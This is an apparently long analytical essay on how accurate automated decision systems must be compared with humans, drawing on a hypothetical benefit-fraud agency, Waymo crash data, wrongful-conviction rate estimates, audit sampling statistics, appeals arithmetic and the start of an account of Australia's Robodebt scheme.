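Because response rates were low, these answers may not represent the country well. The public's demand is also impossible to guarantee at scale, since even a system that caught 99.9% of emergencies would miss 100 out of 100,000. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson says that an AI system can easily avoid missing any serious disease by calling everyone sick, but it would then be useless.

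Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, asked Australian dermatologists which human benchmark AI should meet. For help with diagnosis, 52% wanted it to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist, while 37% would accept average or somewhat better than average accuracy. For melanoma screening by non-specialist health workers, only 38% wanted it to match the best. A lower standard for screening makes sense if the software gives people a check they would otherwise not get. But only 122 dermatologists completed the survey in April and May 2024, a response rate of 16.2%, so those with strong views may be overrepresented.

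People demand less accuracy when it means giving up something else, such as speed. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, asked people to choose between public servants and a faster AI system that wrongly rejected more benefit claims. On average, Americans would accept up to 2.4 percentage points more false rejections to get a decision one week sooner. In Britain the figure was five points.

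Patients with macular disease, which damages central vision, also made choices of this kind about AI that would decide on further treatment. According to *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, they cared much more about the error rate, and about having a second reader check the result, than about whether a human or an AI system made the decision. Survey respondents can name a strict limit without giving anything up, so choices between realistic alternatives are probably better evidence of what people would accept.

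### The case for accepting human parity

Suppose the benefit agency keeps using its average caseworkers until its software can match the best one. The caseworkers will wrongly flag 198,000 honest claims a year, while the software would have wrongly flagged 99,000. Each year of waiting therefore adds 99,000 false positives, and the people affected could reasonably ask why the agency preferred a worse method.

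*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) describes a similar argument about driverless cars from RAND, an American research organization. In 2017, RAND estimated that allowing the cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of additional lives over 30 years. Some of this gain depends on companies improving the cars faster by learning from large numbers of real journeys.

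The argument works only if people would otherwise keep making the decisions. At the same cost ratio, the benefit agency's current setting does about half as much harm as average caseworkers would, but ten times as much as checking no claims. Doing less harm than caseworkers is a good reason to prefer the software to them, but it doesn't show that the agency should use either.

Human parity can also be too strict a standard. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* points out that even a modestly accurate system can be useful if it reduces workloads or gives more people access to care. A patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist may be better off with slightly less accurate software. The right comparison is with what would happen without the software, which might be a decision by an average caseworker, a long wait or no decision.

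### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Driverless cars are one of the best tests of the argument for parity, because people will go on driving if regulators keep the cars off the road. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. They had about 180 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes causing serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

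Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, but it must report crashes to the federal regulator, and outside researchers can check its calculations. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The institute still had to use mileage figures that Waymo provided voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so nobody outside can calculate their crash rates.

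The comparison also needs a correction for crashes that human drivers never report to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be smaller, at about 74%, but the conclusion would be the same.

A more important choice is which human drivers to compare the cars with. Waymo uses everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It argues that this comparison shows how its cars change the existing level of safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo's newer vehicles could also explain some of the gap between its safety record and that of human drivers, but *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims that suggests otherwise. Over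 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars.

Sober and attentive drivers would be harder to beat. If their rate of injury crashes were half the average, Waymo's cars would still have about 64% fewer than those drivers. To match the cars, human drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average. Some careful drivers may have a rate that low, so the figures show that Waymo is much better than the average driver, but not that it is better than the best drivers.

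The 82% figure also compares Waymo's cars with human drivers only on ordinary streets. It excludes freeways, where the cars had serious trouble in late 2026. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eleven incidents involving closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9. Nobody was hurt, but California banned the cars from its freeways because they posed an "imminent hazard" to people in construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, but had not yet found a permanent remedy.

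Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars for driving into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. A software update that Waymo presented as the remedy for cars passing stopped school buses also seems to have failed. Federal investigators are examining why the cars kept passing the buses after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

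These failures don't outweigh the large reduction in injuries on city streets, where keeping Waymo's cars out would probably cause hundreds of avoidable injury crashes. But a good record on city streets doesn't show that the cars are safe on freeways, so regulators can reasonably demand separate evidence for each setting, as California did when it banned the cars from freeways and still allowed them on other roads.

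### Accountability and unfamiliar errors

When a caseworker wrongly stops a claim, the agency can identify who is responsible and who supervises them. If software makes the same mistake, the agency may blame the supplier, and the supplier may blame the agency's data. In a survey about medical AI, Ploug (2021) found that people cared most about physicians keeping final responsibility, ahead of explanations for the system's advice and tests for discrimination.

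Weak accountability is a good objection that a lower error rate doesn't resolve. Having fewer people in her position doesn't help a claimant who has nobody to complain to. The agency should make a specific official answerable for the software's mistakes and give that official the power to correct them. Until it does, each false positive is likely to last longer and do more harm, which justifies giving false positives more weight relative to false negatives and therefore setting a stricter threshold.

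AI systems can also make mistakes that people rarely make. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz gave Knowable Magazine the example of an AI tool that finds 95% of the nodules in lung scans, while radiologists find 90%. Radiologists would find some of the nodules that the tool misses, so replacing radiologists with the tool would harm some patients even though it finds more nodules overall.

Patients whose nodules only the radiologists would find have a real complaint if the tool is used, but so would patients whose nodules only the tool would find if it is rejected. The second group will always be larger, by 50 for every 1,000 nodules. If patients in the two groups face equal harm, the tool shouldn't be rejected because its mistakes are unfamiliar.

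The pattern of errors can change without any type becoming more common. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that when one type of crash falls by more than the total, its share of the remaining crashes falls and other types take up a larger share. Waymo's cars had 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

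Unfamiliar mistakes justify extra caution. Engineers know to test for the errors that people make, but they may not think to test whether a self-driving car will try to pass a line of police vehicles that is deliberately slowing traffic. The same fault may also affect every copy of the software. A regulator can therefore reasonably demand a margin of safety at launch and relax it as evidence accumulates, but a permanently stricter standard would need another justification.

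### More decisions can mean more errors

The number of cases that staff can check limits how many mistakes an agency can make. Suppose its caseworkers have time to check only 1 million of the 10 million claims, chosen at random. About 990,000 of those are honest, and the caseworkers wrongly flag 2% of them, or 19,800. The software halves the error rate to 1% but checks all 10 million claims, so it wrongly flags 99,000, five times as many as the caseworkers.

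The number of automated decisions can grow very quickly. According to an Australian government report quoted by Dong and colleagues, an agency processed 1.3 million claims for unemployment benefit in 55 days, which would normally have taken two and a half years. The pandemic caused the surge in claims, but automation let the agency decide them so fast. Waymo's driverless cars had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), and more than doubled that total in the next nine months.

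An increase in errors is not always a reason to object, because the additional decisions may do good. At its current average rate, Waymo would have had about 97 injury crashes over those additional 144 million miles, compared with about 540 for human drivers. If the passengers would otherwise have traveled in human-driven cars, the growth prevented hundreds of crashes. But if some would have taken a train or stayed at home, some of the 97 crashes were additional harm.

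The benefit agency faces the same issue. If caseworkers catch 70% of the fraud in the claims they check, they find 7,000 fraudulent claims, while the software finds 90,000. But nine million of the claims would go unchecked without the software, so its advantage over caseworkers is irrelevant for those claims. Checking them is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes, and at a cost ratio of 10, only the stricter setting does so.

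Growth in volume is a strong reason not to treat matching human accuracy as a sufficient standard. An agency that promises only to make fewer mistakes per decision can still wrong many more people if it makes far more decisions. It should also state how many decisions it plans to make and get fresh approval before it expands, because a test that compared software with caseworkers on a million claims doesn't settle whether the software should check another nine million.

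### When the operator keeps the gains

Suppose a caseworker costs the agency $20 a claim and the software costs $1. Replacing caseworkers on all ten million claims would save $190 million. If the software wrongly flags 2% of honest claims, the same share as the caseworkers did, claimants are no worse off. But the agency keeps all the savings, and 198,000 honest people still face false accusations.

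The agency could not credibly tell the people it wrongs that it can't afford greater accuracy. If it could halve the error rate by spending $10 million, it would spare 99,000 people a wrong decision for about $100 each and still save $180 million. This is a sound reason to require AI to be more accurate than humans, as long as the improvement is worth its cost. The agency could also share the gain in other ways, such as compensating people it wrongs or deciding claims faster.

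Claimants may not agree with the rest of the public about which trade is fair. Dong and colleagues found that benefit claimants were consistently less willing than non-claimants to let AI make the decisions, by about six points on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. An agency that consults only the general public will hear mostly from people who don't face the errors and who misjudge claimants' views.

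### Demands that rest on distrust

Some people would prefer a human even if the AI system were just as good. When Dong and colleagues told British participants that an AI system was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, their average preference was 45.4 on a scale where 50 was neutral and lower numbers favored public servants. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes research in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed human forecasters. Such a preference isn't evidence that the AI system will do more harm. A similar preference may explain the Copenhagen staff's stricter limit for AI.

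Shariff and colleagues surveyed 1,745 Americans and found that only 11% would ride in a driverless car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Many overestimated how safely they drove. The typical respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people who rated themselves more highly demanded safer driverless cars. But even when a human driver and a driverless car were equally safe, at either 75% or 90% safer than average, people were more willing to ride with the human.

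Some of this caution is rational. A careful driver would put herself at greater risk by switching to a driverless car that was only slightly safer than the average driver. If a small number of dangerous drivers cause many of the crashes, most people could be safer than the average crash rate suggests. Careful drivers can reasonably refuse to ride in such a car, but that is a poor reason to keep driverless cars from everyone else.

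A pedestrian doesn't choose who drives the cars around her, so the average driver is a better benchmark for her than the best driver. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favorably than drivers did. Waymo's cars have since had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

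## Estimating the error rate when most mistakes stay hidden

Wrongful convictions are harder to count than car crashes, because the court record of a wrongful conviction looks much like any other and the error usually stays hidden unless someone reopens the case. False accusations by an AI system are similarly hard to count, so an agency that wants to compare its software with its caseworkers cannot get the error rates it needs from its own files.

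Researchers have studied this problem most closely in American criminal courts. They have used several methods to estimate what share of convicted people are innocent, and their results range from about 0.02% to more than 11%.

### Exonerations count discoveries

In 2006, US Supreme Court Justice Antonin Scalia cited an error rate of 0.027% for American criminal convictions. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (2014) that this figure comes from dividing known exonerations, almost all in murder and rape cases, by all felony convictions, including car theft and tax evasion. The calculation treats every undiscovered mistake as a correct decision. A benefit agency would do the same if it estimated its error rate by dividing successful complaints by ten million claims.

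Whether an error is discovered often depends on luck. *What We Think, What We Know and What We Think We Know* (Gross, 2017) describes the case of Edward Carter, whom a Detroit court convicted of rape in 1974 although he was in custody for theft at the time of the crime. About 30 years later he asked for a DNA test, but the authorities had destroyed the biological evidence. A police officer who helped search for it sent fingerprints from the crime scene to the FBI on his own initiative. They matched a convicted sex offender, and Carter went free in 2010 after more than 35 years in prison. If the officer had not sent the fingerprints, the conviction would still look correct.

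People also look harder for some errors than for others. Homicides make up less than 1% of felony convictions but 42% of the exonerations Gross analyzed. Misdemeanors make up at least 80% of all criminal convictions but only 4% of exonerations. Few lawyers will spend years on a case that led to a fine. Gross and his colleagues could find only 1,900 exonerations over 27 years, but he believes that American courts convicted hundreds of thousands of innocent people in that time.

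Those cases come from the National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three American universities that tries to list every exoneration since 1989. The Registry documented its 3,750th case in November 2025 (National Registry of Exonerations, 2025). *April 14* (Levy, 2026), a blog post that reproduces parts of the Registry's latest annual report, gives 97 exonerations for 2025, the lowest total in any annual report since 2013. That count dates from April 6, 2026, and will rise. The Registry first reported 147 exonerations for 2024 and has since found another 11. It also added 49 cases from earlier years, according to its *April 2025 newsletter* (National Registry of Exonerations, 2025).

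The drop from 147 to 97 doesn't show that courts are making fewer mistakes. Most of these convictions are years old, and the peaks come from group exonerations. In 2022, for example, courts in Cook County, Illinois, cleared 99 people of drug crimes after a scandal over a Chicago police sergeant who had planted drugs and weapons on suspects.

Another group, nearly 140 people from Harris County, Texas, had pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before the laboratory tested the substances, and the tests later found nothing illegal. If the laboratory had stopped testing once a defendant pleaded guilty, the county would have had just as many wrongful convictions and none of these exonerations. Gross thinks these cases strongly suggest that thousands of innocent Americans plead guilty to minor crimes every year, mainly to avoid a long wait in jail.

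### Death sentences and the effect of leaving death row

To get closer to the true rate, Gross and colleagues studied death sentences, because people examine these cases so thoroughly that they find most of the errors. Nearly all prisoners on death row have lawyers, and courts usually review their cases several times. Death sentences are less than 0.1% of American prison sentences but produced about 12% of known exonerations.

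American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004. Researchers counted 117 of them, or 1.6%, as exonerated, but this figure understates the share who were wrongly convicted. Exonerations took about ten years on average, and some prisoners had arrived on death row only a year or two before the study ended. Courts and officials had also moved 2,675 people off death row, usually to serve life in prison. Once a prisoner no longer faces execution, lawyers and judges mostly stop looking for mistakes. Only 10 of the 117 exonerations began after the prisoner had left death row, and the researchers estimate that leaving cuts the rate of exoneration to about an eighth of the rate for prisoners still there.

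They corrected for this with survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients leave a trial early. Exoneration takes the place of death from the disease, and a prisoner who leaves death row counts as a patient who has left the trial. At each step, the method considers only the people who still face execution:

share exonerated = 1 − (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₖ/nₖ)

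Here n is the number of people still under threat at each step and d is the number then exonerated. Suppose courts exonerate 10 of 1,000 death row prisoners in the first decade, then move another 490 off death row. In the second decade they exonerate 10 of the remaining 500. The raw count is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, but the formula gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%.

The estimate from the real data is 4.1% after 21.4 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%. That would mean about 307 of the 7,482 people were innocent, and about 190 of those had not cleared their names by the end of the study.

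The method assumes that prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed, which Gross and colleagues doubt. Executed prisoners were probably less likely to be innocent, because scrutiny increases as an execution approaches. Those resentenced to prison were probably more likely to be innocent, because judges who doubt a prisoner's guilt often reduce the sentence. The resentenced group is nearly three times as large as the executed group. Even if no executed prisoner was innocent, the estimate would still be 4.1% if resentenced prisoners had 1.77 times the average chance of exoneration, and about 3.3% if they had only the average chance.

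An exoneration is also an official decision, not proof of innocence. Cassell (2018), in *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate?*, objects that the list of exonerations behind the 4.1% includes people who won their appeals only because the evidence was too weak. In one of those cases, the court still had a "strong suspicion" that the man was the killer. This criticism is fair, but even if 20% of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall only to 3.3%, still more than a hundred times Scalia's figure.

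The estimate applies only to death sentences. Police and prosecutors may pursue a murder on weaker evidence than they would accept for a burglary, so the error rate for other crimes could be lower. But it is probably higher for people convicted of capital murder and sentenced to life imprisonment, because jurors who still doubt a defendant's guilt tend to choose that sentence.

### Tests and surveys that do not depend on a complaint

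Virginia offered a rare chance to check convictions that nobody had challenged. The state routinely destroyed old forensic evidence, but a laboratory scientist named Mary Jane Burton and people she had trained attached swabs and cuttings to their paper files. Decades later, the state tested these samples for DNA whether or not the convicted person claimed to be innocent.

In *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction* (2017), Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues analyzed DNA test results for convictions from the 1970s and 1980s. Testing gave a usable result in 231 cases that involved sexual assault, and in 45 of them the DNA did not come from the convicted person. The researchers judged that this supported a claim of innocence in 29 cases, or 12.6% of the total. After adjusting for differences between the 231 cases and those without a usable result, they estimated a wrongful conviction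 rate of 11.6%.

They call this an upper bound because a guilty man may leave no DNA, and the DNA at a crime scene may belong to someone unconnected with the crime. They first classified the cases from laboratory files alone. After reading court records, they decided that the DNA evidence was not enough to support innocence in 14 cases they had previously classified as supporting it. In one, a second defendant had testified that both men took part in the rape, and a urologist said the suspect might have been impotent at the time. No case moved in the opposite direction. The team never found the court files for seven of the cases they still counted as supporting innocence.

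Cassell suspects that Burton's files contain more disputed cases than usual. Walsh and colleagues say that the laboratory assigned cases to its scientists at random. This makes Burton's cases typical of the laboratory's work, but the police may have sent evidence there mainly when guilt was in doubt. The team also added five exonerations that had prompted the testing program. If all five involved sexual assault, leaving them out would lower the raw rate from 12.6% to 10.6%. With only 231 cases, the true figure could be between about 8% and 17%, allowing for chance alone. Still, the errors would have to be very concentrated in Burton's files for the true rate in such cases to be below 1%.

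Another approach is to ask prisoners. From an anonymous survey of people entering one state's prisons, researchers estimated that 6% of the convictions were wrongful, ranging from 2% for drunk driving to 40% for rape. Prisoners had nothing to gain by lying, and most accepted that they were guilty. The researchers estimated that only 2% of cases involved false or implausible claims of innocence. But many of the men convicted of rape probably admitted having sex and said that the woman had consented. A man may sincerely believe this and be wrong, and a DNA test can't show whether she consented.

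### Estimates built from several assumptions

Cassell arrives at a far lower figure by multiplying several parts together. He starts with a study by the law professor Michael Risinger of men sentenced to death for rape and murder in the 1980s. DNA had cleared 11 of them, or 3.3% of those in cases where DNA could have settled the matter, and Risinger thought the true rate was at most about 5%. Cassell then makes four calculations for violent crime in general:

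1. He subtracts the 3.3% from the 5%, because DNA tests would now prevent those errors before trial. He rounds the remaining 1.7% up to 2%.
2. He divides this by four, because in most violent crimes nobody disputes who did it. This gives an error rate at trial of 0.5%.
3. He assumes that 20% of wrongly convicted people pleaded guilty, and that 95% of all convictions come from guilty pleas. The error rate for guilty pleas is then 0.5% × 20/80 × 5/95, or 0.0066%.
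4. He averages the two rates according to how common trials and pleas are: 0.05 × 0.5% + 0.95 × 0.0066% = 0.031%.

To allow for uncertainty, he gives a range from half this figure to double it, or 0.016% to 0.062%.

The third step is the weakest. In the Registry, 17% of exonerated people had pleaded guilty, and Cassell raises this to 20% to allow for hidden cases. But courts rarely review guilty pleas, so few wrongful convictions based on them would reach the Registry even if they were common. If 80% of wrongly convicted people had pleaded guilty, Cassell's method would give 0.125%, four times his estimate. The first step also applies a correction from rape and murder cases to all violent crimes, although most are assaults, where DNA seldom helps.

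Thomas (2018), in *Where Have All the Innocents Gone?*, says that Cassell's starting figures are "plucked from the air" and prefers to start with a count of real claims. A North Carolina state commission that investigates claims of innocence from people convicted of felonies closed 1,946 claims between 2007 and 2016. About 160,000 people convicted of felonies passed through the state's prisons in that period. Only ten of the claimants won exoneration through the commission. The error rate would be 0.006% if those ten were the only innocent prisoners, and 1.2% if every claimant was innocent and every innocent prisoner filed a claim.

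Thomas narrows this range by first removing people who did not claim to be completely innocent, which leaves about 1,500. He assumes that 75% of these are guilty, leaving 375 innocent. He then assumes that 90% of innocent prisoners file a claim, which raises the total to 417, or 0.26% of the 160,000. He halves and doubles this result to get a range of roughly 0.125% to 0.5%.

Thomas's figure of 75% is the average of two very different estimates. DNA tests arranged by the Innocence Project, a group that works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, suggest that about 60% of people who ask for a test are guilty. The impression of the head of a similar project in Ohio implies about 90%. Using 60% would give an error rate of 0.42%, and 90% would give 0.10%. Thomas originally assumed that only half of innocent prisoners file a claim, which would give 0.47%, but Cassell persuaded him to raise that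 share.

Thomas has the better starting point because he uses an actual count of claims, but he still has to guess which claimants are telling the truth. If he is right that 375 of them were innocent, the commission cleared fewer than 3% of those 375, mostly because the others had no new evidence.

### Why the estimates differ more than a hundredfold

| Source | Convictions covered | What counts as an error | Estimated rate |
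|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh and colleagues | Sexual assault in Virginia, 1970s and 1980s | DNA and case records support innocence | Up to 11.6% |
| Prisoner survey | Convictions leading to prison in one state | The prisoner says he is innocent | 6% |
| Gross and colleagues | Death sentences, 1973–2004 | Officials would exonerate the prisoner if they kept looking | At least 4.1% |
| Thomas | Felony prisoners in North Carolina, 2007–2016 | The prisoner did not commit the crime | 0.125% to 0.5% |
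| Cassell | Violent crime in the whole country | The court convicted the wrong person | 0.016% to 0.062% |

Part of the gap comes from real differences between crimes. When a stranger commits a rape, the police may depend on a victim who saw him briefly in the dark. After a fight in a bar, a dozen people may be able to name both men. We can therefore infer little about the error rate in bar fights from the error rate in rapes by strangers.

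The estimated error rate depends just as much on which convictions are in the denominator. Thomas points out that if innocent people seldom plead guilty, his overall rate of about 0.26% is compatible with an error rate of 3.4% at trial. About 343 of his 417 innocent prisoners would then be among the 10,000 people convicted at trial, and only 74 among the 150,000 who pleaded guilty. Estimates of 3% and 0.3% could therefore describe the same courts, if the first covers only trial convictions and the second covers all convictions.

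The estimates also define innocence differently. Cassell leaves out people who admit killing someone but acted in self-defense. If a court later clears such people, the Registry counts them in a category for crimes that never happened. According to *April 14*, that category made up 31 of the 97 exonerations in 2025. A benefit agency faces a similar choice about a claimant who misread a form and failed to report some income. If the agency counts her as a fraudster, its false positive rate falls even though the software hasn't improved.

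In a country with a million felony convictions a year, Cassell's central estimate would mean about 310 innocent people convicted annually, and Thomas's about 2,600. Nobody has measured the rate well enough to choose between them. The estimate for death sentences is much more reliable because it comes from cases that people kept investigating. The low rates for ordinary crimes depend heavily on guilty pleas being accurate, though courts check those convictions least.

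### Wrongful acquittals are harder to count

Laudan's claim that wrongly released offenders commit 112,000 violent felonies a year requires an estimate of how many guilty people escape conviction, and no registry lists them. American courts cannot try someone again for the same crime after an acquittal, so the police have little reason to keep looking for evidence. The Virginia program tested samples only from cases that had ended in conviction, though the same tests could have identified guilty people who had been acquitted.

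One can still argue that most acquitted defendants are guilty. As Cassell notes, a case reaches trial only if a court finds probable cause and a prosecutor thinks the evidence is strong enough to convict. A juror who requires 90% certainty will also acquit a defendant she thinks is 85% likely to be guilty. But this reasoning doesn't establish whether, say, 600 or 900 of every 1,000 acquitted defendants are guilty. Laudan also includes people whose charges prosecutors dropped, and their cases have no verdict to reason from. Findley therefore seems right that nobody can count false acquittals reliably, but that doesn't mean they are rare.

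Disagreement between decision-makers can show that errors exist and give a minimum error rate. Cassell discusses research in which juries considering the same facts reached different verdicts in 12.5% of cases. If two juries disagree about whether someone committed a crime, one of them must be wrong about the facts, so at least 6.25% of the verdicts in such a comparison are mistaken, in one direction or the other. Cassell rightly objects that this does not show how many defendants were innocent. A benefit agency could give the same files to two caseworkers who don't consult each other. Their average error rate must be at least half the rate at which they disagree.

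### Auditing a random sample of all decisions

The Virginia tests are a good model for checking an AI system because they covered people who had never complained and used evidence that the courts had not seen. A benefit agency can improve on them by sampling claims at random and including those it paid as well as those it stopped. Appeals would also reveal some errors, but they would miss those affecting people who don't appeal.

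Suppose the agency audits n claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 audits with no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than one decision in 1,000 is wrong. But a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean 10,000 errors in ten million claims.

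| Audits without an error | Highest error rate still plausible | Errors that would mean in 10 million claims | Time at 20 minutes per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 hours |

The work in the last row would take about 550 full-time staff a year. A supplier that promises no more than one error in a million decisions can't have confirmed that rate by testing a few thousand cases.

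The invented benefit system makes many more mistakes than that, so an audit will find some, but how many depends on which claims the agency samples. A random sample of 1,000 from all ten million claims would include only about ten false positives and one miss. If the agency instead draws 1,000 claims from the 189,000 flagged ones, about 524 will be honest. The agency can then estimate that the system wrongly flags between 93,000 and 105,000 people, which is precise enough for most purposes.

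Misses are much harder to estimate because the 10,000 fraudulent claims the system overlooks are spread among 9.8 million unflagged claims. A sample of 3,000 unflagged claims would contain about three of them. If the auditors found exactly three, the true number of misses could be anywhere from about 2,000 to 29,000, and the system might be catching between 76% and 98% of fraud. With 100,000 audits, the range for misses would shrink to between 8,000 and 12,000.

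Random selection gives every claim the same chance of being audited, which protects the agency from being misled by errors that cluster together. If it audited 3,000 claims from a single office, it could miss errors concentrated in other offices. Even with random selection, an audit that finds no errors doesn't show that the next version of the software will be accurate, or that the current one works well for every group. If 1% of claimants are seasonal workers, a sample of 3,000 will include only about 30 of them, and finding no errors in those 30 cases rules out only an error rate above about 10%. To estimate their error rate more precisely, the agency would need to sample seasonal workers separately.

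Most people in a random audit are honest, and the agency has no reason to suspect them. It should keep paying them during the audit and do as much of the checking as it can without their help.

### When the auditors are wrong too

An audit is itself a test, with its own false positives and misses. Let s be the share of real errors that auditors detect, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly call errors. If the true error rate is p, they will report a rate of

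p × s + (1 − p) × f

When errors are rare, auditors' false alarms can far outnumber the real errors they find. Suppose 0.1% of unflagged claims are fraudulent, and auditors recognize all of these but also wrongly suspect 0.5% of the honest ones. They will report that 0.6% of unflagged claims are fraudulent, and the agency will think the system missed about 59,000 fraudsters instead of 10,000. The agency might then lower the threshold for flagging claims and wrongly flag many more people.

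Auditors who overlook errors cause the opposite problem. If they notice only one error in ten, 3,000 audits that find no errors rule out only an error rate above 1%, or 100,000 mistakes in ten million claims. Auditors can easily miss errors when they share the system's assumptions. If the software treats everyone at the same address as one household and the auditors learned the same rule, they will approve its mistakes about lodgers.

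Thomas describes the case of Henry McCollum, a man with an intellectual disability who signed a confession to the rape and murder of a child in North Carolina in 1983, after five hours with the police. The confession contradicted physical evidence and his half-brother's confession, and the two other men they accused had solid alibis. Even so, McCollum spent 31 years on death row. The commission's investigators then found that DNA on a cigarette butt from the scene matched a serial rapist who had lived next to the field where the body lay. This new evidence was much more useful than another reading of the confession would have been.

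For the same reason, benefit auditors should ask an employer or a bank for the facts instead of rereading the records the software used. They should also judge each claim before they learn whether the system flagged it. To estimate how many errors the auditors miss, the agency can secretly add files with known mistakes. If the auditors spot 80 of 100, the agency can estimate s at 80%, though real mistakes may be harder to spot than the ones it thought to plant.

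Two auditors who work separately can also help to estimate how many errors neither of them found. If the first finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the second auditor has found half of the first one's errors. If she finds half of all errors, there must be about 60 in total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

Together they found 50, so about ten remain hidden. But this estimate works only if they miss errors independently of each other. If the agency's training left both of them unable to recognize another 40 errors, the formula will still give 60 when the true total is 100.

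Some cases will remain in dispute even after a careful audit, as in Virginia. Suppose auditors review 1,000 flagged claims, find 450 clearly honest and 400 clearly fraudulent, and cannot agree on the other 150. The agency should report a false discovery rate between 45% and 60%. Dropping the disputed claims would give 53%, which is more precise than the evidence allows. Auditing more claims would not narrow the range if the auditors disagree about what counts as fraud. The agency would first have to decide, for example, whether a claimant who misread the form committed fraud.

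## Counting what review and appeal correct

A wrong decision does less harm if someone soon corrects it. A claimant whose payments stop for a week may have to borrow from a friend, but one who goes a year without them may lose her home. The harm of a false positive therefore depends on how severe its effects are, how long they last and how likely anyone is to correct the mistake. The larger the share of mistakes that an agency's appeals process reaches, the stronger its case for tolerating more false positives than an agency without one.

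### The arithmetic of appeals

Suppose the benefit agency stops payment on all 189,000 flagged claims, and 10% of the 99,000 honest claimants among them appeal. If 80% of those appeals succeed, the agency corrects 7,920 mistakes and leaves 91,080 uncorrected. It overturns about 4% of its flags, although 52% were wrong, so the overturn rate understates the error rate by a factor of more than 12.

The share of appeals that succeed is a better warning, but it depends on who appeals. If 10% of the 90,000 flagged fraudsters also appeal and all of them lose, 42% of appeals succeed. If only 2% of the fraudsters appeal, the figure is 68%. Either figure should prompt the agency to check the uncontested flags, though neither equals the false discovery rate.

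Suppose that a successful appeal takes three months, and that an honest claimant who never wins an appeal goes without payment for a year. A wrongly flagged claimant then loses an average of 0.08 × 3 + 0.92 × 12, or about 11.3 months of payments.

| Change to the appeals process | Mistakes corrected | Average months without payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11.3 |
| Decide appeals in one month | 8% | 11.1 |
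| Let every honest appellant win | 10% | 11.1 |
| Keep paying claimants while they appeal | 8% | 11.0 |
| Persuade half of honest claimants to appeal | 40% | 8.4 |

Faster and fairer appeals barely change the average, because 90% of the people wronged never appeal. Even the last change justifies only a slightly lower threshold. If harm is proportional to the time without payment, that change reduces a cost ratio of 10 to about 7.4 and the threshold from 91% to 88%. Some harm also remains after the correction, since back payments do not recover a lost home.

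### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency ran a program, commonly called Robodebt, from early 2015 to late 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. According to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the agency compared tax office data with the income recipients had reported. If nobody explained a difference, it calculated the debt from an average of the tax data.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. The rule, which used simple arithmetic and no machine learning, would average her income over the year's 26 fortnights. The result is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden earnings throughout her claim. An expert witness to the later public inquiry pointed out in The Conversation that averaging assumes stable earnings, which many people on benefits lack.

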